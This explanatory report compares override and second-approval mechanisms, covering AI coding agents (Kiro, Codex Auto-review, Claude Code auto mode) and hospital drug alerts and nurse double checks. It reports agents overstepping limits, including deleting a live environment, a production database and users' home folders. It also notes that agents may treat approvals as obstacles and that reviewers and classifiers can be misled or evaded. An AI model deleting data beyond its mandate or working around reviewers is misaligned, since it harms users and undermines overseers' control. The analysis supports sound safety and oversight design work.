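Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the request goes to the person running the session, so it does not add a second approver. That person asked for the work, wants it finished and, in this case, also supplied the permissions. GitHub does not count a requester's approval of Copilot's code for much the same reason.

The prompt can still catch an agent that has misunderstood its instructions, and an engineer who saw the words "delete the environment" might well have refused. But it cannot catch the engineer's own mistake, because an engineer who wrongly believes that an environment is a spare copy will still believe it when the prompt appears.

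The engineer can also turn off the confirmation prompt. Kiro's *Security considerations* describes commands that bypass confirmation and warns users never to use them in production. For example, if asked to "optimize" a group of rented servers, Kiro might shut down running servers. The page says users are responsible for everything Kiro does, but its warning doesn't require a second person's approval.

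Kiro's current documentation also complicates the claim about defaults. Kiro's *Autopilot*, last updated in August 2026, describes a default mode in which the agent can run commands without approval at each step. According to Kiro's *Permissions*, however, Kiro prompts the user before anything outside a short list of low-risk operations unless the user has set other rules. Both pages describe later versions of the product, so they don't establish what the engineer saw in December 2025. One person made the decision either way, whether by approving a prompt or through an earlier setting that let Kiro proceed without one.

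Kiro lets administrators set rules for the whole organisation and applies the strictest relevant rule, so an engineer cannot lift an administrator's ban. An administrator can also require Kiro to get approval before acting, but the engineer still gives that approval.

### Whether a second engineer would have stopped it

A second engineer would probably have stopped the deletion if they had seen the plan before Kiro acted and known that the environment was live. The problem was easier to spot than a subtle fault in thousands of lines of code. Anyone who runs online services would want to know whether customers were using the environment and how long the rebuild would take. The engineer might also have suggested building the replacement before deleting the old environment.

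Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, went further. She told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, and that nobody should have that much access without peer review, whether or not they use AI.

The reviewer's knowledge matters because deleting and rebuilding an environment is routine in testing. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation failed to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. It was supposed to clean up duplicates but erased the live site, including a database with years of course data, which Grigorev later recovered with help from AWS support. A colleague who saw only a request to remove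 duplicates would probably have approved it. To catch the mistake, the colleague would have had to check what the duplicates were.

A second approval also depends on the reviewer actually looking at the request. One Amazon engineer, speaking anonymously, told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". In a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget and run by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey is weak evidence about second approvers because it asked developers about their own checks. A request to delete a live environment is also much shorter than most code changes and easier to recognise as dangerous.

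When the second person approves could matter more than how carefully they review. Suppose the engineers had asked a colleague to approve using Kiro on the fault, and Kiro had made its plan an hour later. The colleague would have approved a repair without knowing about the deletion. To prevent this, the approval has to be for the exact command, so Kiro must stop and wait once it has chosen one.

### Peer review and the disputed rules of March 2026

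The best-documented remedy is mandatory peer review for production access, which Amazon described in its own statement. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* also mentions staff training. The Decoder considered the new measures hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that the outage was simply user error. That seems too harsh, because peer review is meant to catch users' errors. But Amazon could have blamed the engineer's role and corrected only that. Making review mandatory suggests that it also saw the missing review as a weakness.

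How much the remedy helps depends on details that Amazon has not given. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a "peer", or whether the rule covers production access for an agent. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for an afternoon and the agent inherits it, the agent could still delete an environment without anyone else seeing the plan. Requiring approval for each destructive command would prevent this, but it would also cause more interruptions.

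A separate dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. An internal document prepared for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote of introducing "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site, according to documents CNBC obtained.

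The Financial Times reported a more specific rule that would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon already had ordinary code review, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the separate approval for AI-assisted work as new. But Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that these engineers do not need such a sign-off.

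In a public correction, Amazon also rejected reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error do more damage than they should have. Restricting the tool's permissions would not have prevented this, because the engineer made the change. A colleague familiar with the system might have noticed that the advice was out of date.

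NDTV, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems. Engineers would have to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the requirement applies to every change, whether or not anyone used AI. Such a rule would also be easier to enforce than one that covers only AI-assisted changes, because an engineer in a hurry could avoid the extra review by not mentioning the AI.

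The reported sign-off rule might not have covered the Kiro incident, since it exempts senior engineers and Amazon has not disclosed how senior the engineer involved in December was. The rule would also add work for people who already spend much of their time correcting AI output. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, in which nearly 30% of senior developers said fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. Amazon's leadership has also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, so senior engineers would have more and more changes to approve.

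## AI agents whose blocked actions the user can approve

Amazon says Kiro asks the person running it for permission before it acts. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can ask a second AI model for permission. If that model blocks an action, the user can often lift the veto. Because the user also requested the work, the person who can lift the veto may want the action to go ahead.

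### How an agent asks to pass a limit

A coding agent often works inside a *sandbox*, a set of limits that the computer enforces on what the agent's commands can read, change or reach over a network. In Codex's default mode, the agent can read files, edit them in certain folders and run local commands within those limits. It has to ask the user before doing anything else, such as fetching a web page. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve the action once, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

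Until April 2026, Codex users who disliked the interruptions could switch to Full Access, which removes both the approval requests and the sandbox's protection. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) presented an intermediate option in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Auto-review sends each approval request to a separate Codex agent that only decides whether the action should run. They used a separate agent because the main agent is rewarded in training for finishing the user's task, so it may treat an approval request as an obstacle to get past.

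Auto-review does not change the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The second agent therefore receives only the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, not the commands that run inside the sandbox.

### One denied request in Codex

Suppose a developer asks Codex to speed up a slow set of tests. Codex finds that the tests load a large folder of old data on a shared drive, outside the folders it may change, and asks to delete the folder. The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session, which includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant commands and their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts without changing anything, but OpenAI says it rarely does.

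The reviewer denies the request because the developer never mentioned the folder and the deletion would be irreversible. Codex receives this explanation and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It may continue only in a materially safer way, such as by making the tests skip the folder. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the developer.

The developer knows that the folder is a leftover copy, so they run `/approve`, which lists up to ten recent denials, and select this one. The approval is narrower than most, covering only one retry of that exact deletion in the same context.

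The retry goes back to the reviewer before Codex can run the deletion, with a marker showing that the user has approved it. The reviewer can then allow the deletion, since it has the consent that was missing. It can also deny it again if its policy doesn't let users overrule that class of denial. For example, a company's policy might forbid Codex to delete anything on the shared drive, even with the developer's approval.

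For that class of action, lifting the veto requires approval from both the developer and the reviewer. For others, the developer's approval is probably enough, because OpenAI designed the reviewer to approve even some risky actions that the user has explicitly requested. Developers on their own machines can also rewrite the reviewer's policy in a settings file, or switch to Full Access and skip the reviewer. A company's policy overrides the developer's, but it offers little protection if the developer can still turn Auto-review off.

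Codex also limits how often an agent can try. It interrupts the work after three denials in a row, or after ten denials among the last 50 reviews in the same *turn* (the work that follows one message from the user). Any outcome other than a denial resets the first count, so an agent that mixed refused requests with harmless ones would avoid the first limit, though it might still reach the second.

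### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's case for Auto-review rests largely on what users did to avoid approval prompts. Some switched to Full Access, and others wrote rules that let every command with a certain beginning run outside the sandbox. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command starting with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program it writes. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks switched off. Users who kept answering the prompts sometimes approved commands they didn't fully understand, out of inexperience or fatigue.

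Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files, most often in Full Access mode without Auto-review. To create a temporary folder, the model tried to change the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, but it deleted the home folder by mistake.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how much Auto-review reduces interruptions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

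The reviewer's approval rate of about 99% shows that it rarely interrupts work, but is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with its own staff's approvals. If tired staff had approved some requests without reading them, a reviewer that agreed with them would have made the same mistakes.

OpenAI tested safety separately, on artificial cases. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of those in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, such as by weakening security or destroying data. It also stopped 99.3% of actions caused by *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a file or web page. The second figure excludes destructive deletions and data tampering, and including them lowers it to 90.2%. OpenAI says the missed cases were mostly not serious and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decision to allow them.

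A reviewer that misses about 10% of the requests it should deny would let about 26% of them through within three attempts if it judged each attempt independently. This helps explain why Codex stops the work after a few denials.

OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and a model that was hiding its aims could make a harmful request look ordinary. The reviewer is itself a Codex agent, so it may also miss the same problems as the main agent. Copilot's reviewer may likewise miss the same problems as the Copilot agent that writes code.

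### Who can lift a block in Claude Code

Claude Code's equivalent is *auto mode*, which Anthropic made the default on several plans in August 2026. A second model, the classifier, reviews most shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and network operations before they run. Routine edits in the project folder skip this review.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user can clear many blocks by saying in the conversation that the action is allowed. The user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, a *force push* overwrites the history of a branch that other people may be using. "You can force-push" doesn't clear the block, because the user hasn't named the branch. An approval normally covers one action, unless the user makes it a standing permission. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for Claude to retry.

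Some blocks are harder to lift. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* separates soft rules, which the user's stated intent can override, from hard rules, which it cannot. Administrators can also set deny rules, which take effect before the request reaches the classifier.

| What blocks the action | The user names the exact action in the chat | The user leaves auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| A soft rule, such as the one against force pushes | The classifier can allow it | The user can approve it at a prompt |
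| A hard rule, such as the one against sending secrets outside | The block stays | The user can approve it at a prompt |
| A deny rule in the company's managed settings | The block stays | The block stays |

Only the deny rule prevents the user from approving a blocked action. A developer can override even an organisation's own soft rules by adding a personal exception. A deny rule governs only what Claude Code does, so a developer with the necessary rights could still type the command in an ordinary terminal.

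Users can place vetoes too. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction in a later message. Claude cannot lift it by deciding that the user has finished reviewing. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If this removes the message containing the restriction, the veto disappears without anyone lifting it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

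Several of the classifier's rules stop the agent from clearing its own blocks. By default, Claude may not send keystrokes to its own interface, approve its own pull request, or merge a pull request that no human has approved. The classifier also ignores exceptions written in the project's settings files, because someone could put an exception there along with the code. GitHub's Copilot reviewer, by contrast, reads its instructions from the branch under review.

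The classifier also receives less information than Codex's reviewer. Anthropic removes Claude's own messages so that Claude cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of Claude's commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that including this material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. Without it, though, the classifier can't always check facts. If Claude asks to cancel a particular job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether Claude looked up the job or made it up.

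After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about each action. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Codex stops the work after repeated denials, whereas Claude Code leaves the decision to the user at a point when the blocks may be a sign that something is wrong. According to Anthropic, though, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier knows too little about the user's systems.

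### How often users and classifiers miss a dangerous command

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts by Anthropic's earlier count, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic says most of these prompts probably concerned safe commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence for this because most requests are harmless. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and OpenAI's reviewer approves a larger share than Claude Code users do.

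Users' settings are stronger evidence. In June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which Anthropic regards as practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules because commands matching them would otherwise skip the classifier.

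In an experiment Anthropic also ran, a research company hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

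The classifier blocked 937 commands, 800 of which a tester had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so having a tester check everything the classifier let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89% to 89.6%. If testers had instead been able to lift the classifier's blocks, and had judged as they did in the experiment, they would have released those 800 commands. A warning that the classifier had already blocked the command would probably have made them check more carefully, but the experiment did not test that.

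Anthropic makes the product that performed best, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also favored auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not assigned to a mode at random, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

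The classifier did less well in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, missing 17%, or about nine. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action by hand. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

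Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a comparison with Codex, using 720 prompt-injection attacks on each setup. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap seems to come from the models rather than their reviewers, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without auto mode. In Full Access, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

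### Whether the user should have the last word

Users know things that a second model can only infer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked for a force push, but the classifier might treat the request as permission for one. The user can settle such a question at once. A user who owns the machine may also be the only person the action could hurt, in which case asking somebody else to decide would cause delay without protecting anyone.

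For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer agents' requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it suited the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. These are sensible grounds for lifting a veto. But time pressure also affected how closely the practitioners looked. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

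*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Reading the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the survey can't show whether this explains the difference. Its participants were also not a representative sample.

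A more attentive user would still face uninformative prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 problem reports partly to failures in user review. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. A prompt typically shows the command rather than its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

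Letting users decide in advance, while they are still fresh, does not obviously solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set one standing rule for each kind of consequence before supervising a simulated day of an agent's work. Some rules told the agent to ask, so the participant still had to decide later. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the 113-participant study, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

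The user is therefore a better judge of what they meant than of what a command will do. Codex's override makes some use of this difference, because the user consents and the reviewer checks the action again. The argument from ownership also has limits, because the developer in the earlier example owns the laptop but not the shared drive, and colleagues may need the data in that folder. Someone responsible for the drive should have to agree to such a deletion, and neither `/approve` nor a message to Claude involves that person.

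### Whether the software obeys the answer

An approval or a rejection has an effect only if the software acts on it. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* by checking what changed in the affected systems rather than what the agent reported. They required approved actions to happen and rejected actions not to. If they had counted only the rejections, an agent that took no actions would have received a perfect score.

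The main test placed three models in a simulated shop, where an agent could cancel orders or change addresses. Each model faced 100 situations twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. None of the 300 rejected actions took place. Of the 300 approved actions, 293 took place and seven remained unfinished, four with GPT-6.1-Sol and three with Claude Haiku 5.5.

In most of the seven cases, the agent asked again about something the user had already approved. One of these repeat questions was reasonable, because the agent had found a price difference that the user needed to know about. The others were unnecessary and could make approval fatigue worse. When the prompt restated exactly what the user had approved, GPT-6.1-Sol completed all 150 approved runs, up from 142. The runs covered only 30 tasks, so the improvement may have been luck.

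The software that runs the agents lost more approvals than the models did. When a user sent two approvals in one reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of the approved actions, in all three tasks tested and with every model. Sending the approvals in separate replies avoided the fault. CrewAI, another toolkit for building agents, recorded approvals but did not always reschedule the approved step after a pause. It omitted 336 of 672 approved actions, although it held back every rejected one. Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling in a copy of the software, and all 672 approved actions then went ahead.

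Agno, a third toolkit, sometimes carried out an action after the user had withdrawn the approval. In these tests, the user first approved one bank transfer, then cancelled it and approved another. With each of the three models, Agno made the old transfer in all four such runs, because it acted on the stored approval before it read the new message. It also made transfers that the user had approved only on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account, after another payment had used up the money. Deng and colleagues recommend that software keep the user's latest decision, with its conditions, and carry it through every later step. (The accounts were simulated, so nobody lost money.)

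Deng and colleagues found the failures that matter most for a veto in n8n, a tool for building automated workflows from ready-made steps. They started with 100 published workflows that contained an approval step, 59 of which allowed a fair comparison between approving and rejecting. After a rejection, 55 of the 59 held the action back and four carried it out. The four cases don't show how common the fault is elsewhere, because the researchers picked workflows whose approval steps they could interpret.

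Three of the four workflows never checked the person's answer. Whichever button the person pressed, one workflow sent a reply to a customer, another queued a video for production, and the third published a social media post. Their builders would need to add a step that reads the decision, and Deng and colleagues provide a tool that looks for this omission. The fourth workflow followed its rejection route but recorded the item's status as "Approved" at the end. Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it.

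## Drug alerts that the prescriber can override

Hospitals used software to block people's decisions long before there were AI agents to supervise. In many hospitals, doctors enter prescriptions into a *computerised physician order entry* (CPOE) system, which compares each order with the patient's record. If two drugs interact dangerously, for example, the system shows an alert. The doctor who wrote the order then usually decides whether to go ahead.

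A doctor might order the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Bactrim) for an infection in a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. An alert warns that the two drugs together can cause bleeding. The doctor picks "will monitor" from a list of reasons, and the order goes through. A software rule raised this veto, and the doctor who proposed the prescription cleared it. The software records the reason, as GitHub does when someone dismisses a review, but nobody has to accept the reason before the order goes through. A pharmacist might still query the order later.

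This kind of alert is a *soft stop*, which usually requires only that the user acknowledge it, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. A soft stop is barely a veto, since the prescriber can clear it with a click. A *hard stop* prevents the user from continuing, though some hard stops let the order proceed after a significant extra step, such as a call to a pharmacist.

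### What a high override rate shows

Clinicians override most drug alerts. A systematic review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, cites a range of 49% to 96% from 2006 work by van der Sijs and colleagues, who found only nine studies that reported override rates. In a study published in 2019, prescribers at one urban medical centre placed about 242,000 medication orders in five months. About a quarter of the orders set off at least one alert, and prescribers accepted only 5.3% of the alerts.

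Many alerts have little relevance to the patient, so these rates don't show that prescribers are careless. Two hospitals could both have an override rate of 90%, with 50 of every 1,000 alerts pointing to a real danger. At the first, doctors might read every alert and override 900 harmless ones. At the second, they might click without reading and override about 45 of the 50 dangerous ones.

Some alerts are wrong. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports that in a pilot trial from August 2022 to April 2023, incomplete data caused false alerts about newer anti-clotting drugs in 16 of 243 cases (6.6%). A doctor who knows the missing fact, such as a recent kidney test result from another hospital, is right to override such an alert.

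How a study defines an override also matters. One review of alert designs counted an alert as accepted only if the prescriber changed the prescription, and explicitly did not count an intention to monitor the patient. By that standard, the doctor in the example ignored the alert, even if regular blood tests would have revealed a problem in time.

In a 2026 overview of 22 systematic reviews, the most common measures were the number of alerts and the rates at which doctors overrode or accepted them. Only one of the reviews gave a working definition of *alert fatigue*, the tendency to dismiss alerts because there are so many of them. Users of AI agents seem to develop a similar habit with permission prompts. Finding out how many overrides are harmful requires comparing the overridden orders with the patients' records, which takes far more work than counting overrides.

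The medical centre in the 2019 study tried to reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold for interaction alerts from "intermediate" to "severe". The rule-setter thus lifted a whole class of vetoes at once, without anyone looking at an individual patient. The change may still be an improvement if doctors pay more attention to the alerts that remain.

Another approach is to make prescribers justify each override. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this on orders that combined warfarin with NSAIDs, a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. The trial had 1,865 participants, according to a registry entry reproduced by Veeva. One group saw an alert that prompted them for a "reason for override", and the other saw ordinary warning messages.

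The alert that asked for a reason did no better than the ordinary warning. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.22, where 1 would mean no difference, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 2.16 is wide enough to include a moderate benefit. But typing a reason is a small obstacle for someone who has already decided to prescribe the drug, particularly if nobody reads it.

### A block that was harder to lift

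Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania got a very different result in its second trial, also published in 2010. That trial tested a stronger block on another combination, warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the pair in the opening example. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter."

The trial began at two Philadelphia hospitals on August 9, 2006. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the researchers gave each of 1,981 clinicians a random number, ranked them by it, and put the first half in the intervention group. The final analysis included 1,971 of them (1,872 resident physicians and 99 nurse practitioners).

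In the intervention group, the block appeared when a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already receiving the other, or ordered both at once. The clinician saw a message that the system could not process the order because of a significant potential interaction. The clinician could then get the drug either by stating in the order that it was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia (a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weakened immune systems) or by bypassing the computer and phoning the pharmacist.

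The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop" because of these exceptions. A phone call brought in a second person, but stating the purpose did not. HealthExec mentions no check on whether the stated purpose was true, so a prescriber willing to enter a false one could probably have lifted the block alone.

In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber and recommended against the combination, which was already the hospitals' practice. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?* instead says the control group's prescribers got a pop-up warning they could easily override. The pharmacist version is more reliable because it appears in both the university's account and the trial's registry entry, which MedPath's *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin* reproduces.

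So the trial compared a block with advice from a pharmacist, rather than with no oversight. In the control group, the order went ahead if the prescriber disagreed with the pharmacist or did nothing, whereas in the intervention group, the patient did not get the drug if the prescriber did nothing.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert.

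| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin orders | 3,167 | 3,630 |
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole orders | 1,036 | 993 |
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

After adjustment, the odds that a clinician would reorder the drug were about an eighth as high with the block as without it (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). Clinicians in the intervention group still reordered the drug after more than two in five alerts, a total of 83 cases, and in 78 of them the drug was warfarin. HealthExec does not report in how many of the 83 cases the clinician stated the exempt purpose and in how many the clinician spoke to the pharmacist, so it is unclear how often a second person agreed to the combination.

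The ten-minute measure also has weaknesses. If a pharmacist in the control group phoned half an hour later and persuaded the doctor to cancel, the cancellation would not have counted. In the intervention group, an order placed by telephone might have counted as a success if nobody entered it in the computer. Both problems would make the block look more effective than it was. They probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.5% and 57.2%, but the true effect may be smaller.

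### Four delayed treatments

The university's ethics board ended the trial on February 13, 2007, about six months into a planned seven, because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two waited for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm.

The board at first objected to the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the control group's patients looked unethical. It allowed the trial on condition that the researchers monitor patients and stop early if any were being harmed. The board wanted this monitoring largely to protect the control group, but the monitoring exposed the delays in the intervention group.

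Strom thought the delays probably happened because clinicians got distracted while prescribing and never phoned the pharmacist. If so, nobody decided that these four patients should go without their drugs. The block stayed in place because the only person who knew about it had moved on. This is a different failure from a pharmacist wrongly refusing to lift the block, and a more careful pharmacist would not fix it.

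In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston called the two antibiotic delays "especially concerning". According to HCPLive, he reasoned that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the best drug for some serious infections, and that going without it was riskier for these patients than taking it with warfarin. The drugs do interact, but the alert could not take the infection into account, which is why somebody must be able to lift such a block quickly.

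The researchers may have counted some of this harm as success. Their 111 desirable responses would include any clinician who gave up on a necessary antibiotic, along with those who sensibly chose a different drug. The responses in the cases of the four patients whose treatment was delayed may be among the 111.

If clinicians in the intervention group had responded like those in the control group, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have ended without a reorder. In fact 111 did, so the block stopped about 85 additional orders. There were four known treatment delays, or roughly one for every 21 additional orders stopped, but with so few delays the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. Whether the block was worthwhile depends on how many of the patients involved would otherwise have bled. The registry entry lists the number of combined orders, accidental interruptions of warfarin and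 delays in necessary antibiotic treatment as outcomes, but not bleeding.

AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes that the hospitals dropped the block. By the time the results appeared in 2010, pharmacists were again calling prescribers who ordered both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, which was sometimes justified, for example in people with HIV.

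Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was a block on prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant patient. A doctor should almost never prescribe isotretinoin during pregnancy, so a block with no exceptions would delay very little necessary care. But some patients need warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, so someone must be able to lift any block on that pair in time.

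Strom also suggested that a simpler procedure might reduce the delays. One possibility is to keep the block but have the system contact the pharmacist automatically, so that the order no longer depends on a busy doctor remembering to call. The pharmacist could then release the order or propose another drug. This would require a pharmacist on duty at all hours, and the trial did not test it.

Some newer alerts offer help from a pharmacist without requiring it. *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing* mentions an alert that let prescribers ask a specialist pharmacist to make the change for them. This helps a doctor who agrees with the alert but lacks time to act on it. A doctor who disagrees can still lift the veto without consulting anybody. In the paper's own trial, a programming error disrupted the delivery of notifications to prescribers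 for seven months, so a hospital that relies on software to bring in a second person should check that the messages arrive.

### When a second nurse checks the dose

Hospitals also use second checkers at the bedside, where a nurse must ask a colleague to check the dose of certain drugs before giving them, and the colleague can stop it. In principle, this provides the kind of independent approval that was missing in Strom's study, where prescribers could clear the block themselves by stating a purpose.

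A team led by Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University studied this at a children's hospital in Sydney between April and September 2016. Trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared each observed dose with the patient's chart to find errors.

The hospital required an *independent* check for most drugs. The second nurse had to verify the order, the calculation and the prepared dose without hearing the first nurse's answers. In a *primed* check, the first nurse instead reveals something that the second is supposed to work out. For example, the first nurse might hold up a syringe and say, "This is four millilitres, can you check it?" The second nurse is then likely to look for four millilitres and may not notice that the correct dose was two.

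Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, only 36 (1.0%) got an independent one. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed check, and the remaining 231 (6.5%) got an incomplete check or none. The nurses knew they were being watched, so independent checks may have been even rarer on ordinary days. The hospital's written policy explained the procedure step by step and stressed independence. A manager who checked only whether a second nurse was involved would have concluded that nurses almost always followed the rule.

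These checks had no clear effect on errors. The observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates are high partly because the researchers counted every departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing. But 11.3% of the doses that two nurses had checked involved errors that could have caused moderate or serious harm.

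After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds ratio for an error was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21. The comparison group had only 231 doses, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit, though it makes a large one unlikely. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, and Westbrook's team estimated that required checks used about 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital, costing about A$2.7 million a year.

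Voluntary checks gave better results. Nurses asked for a second nurse to check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. The error rate was 29 per 100 for these doses and 37 per 100 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a voluntary check. Most of the difference seemed to come from fewer mistakes in dose size.

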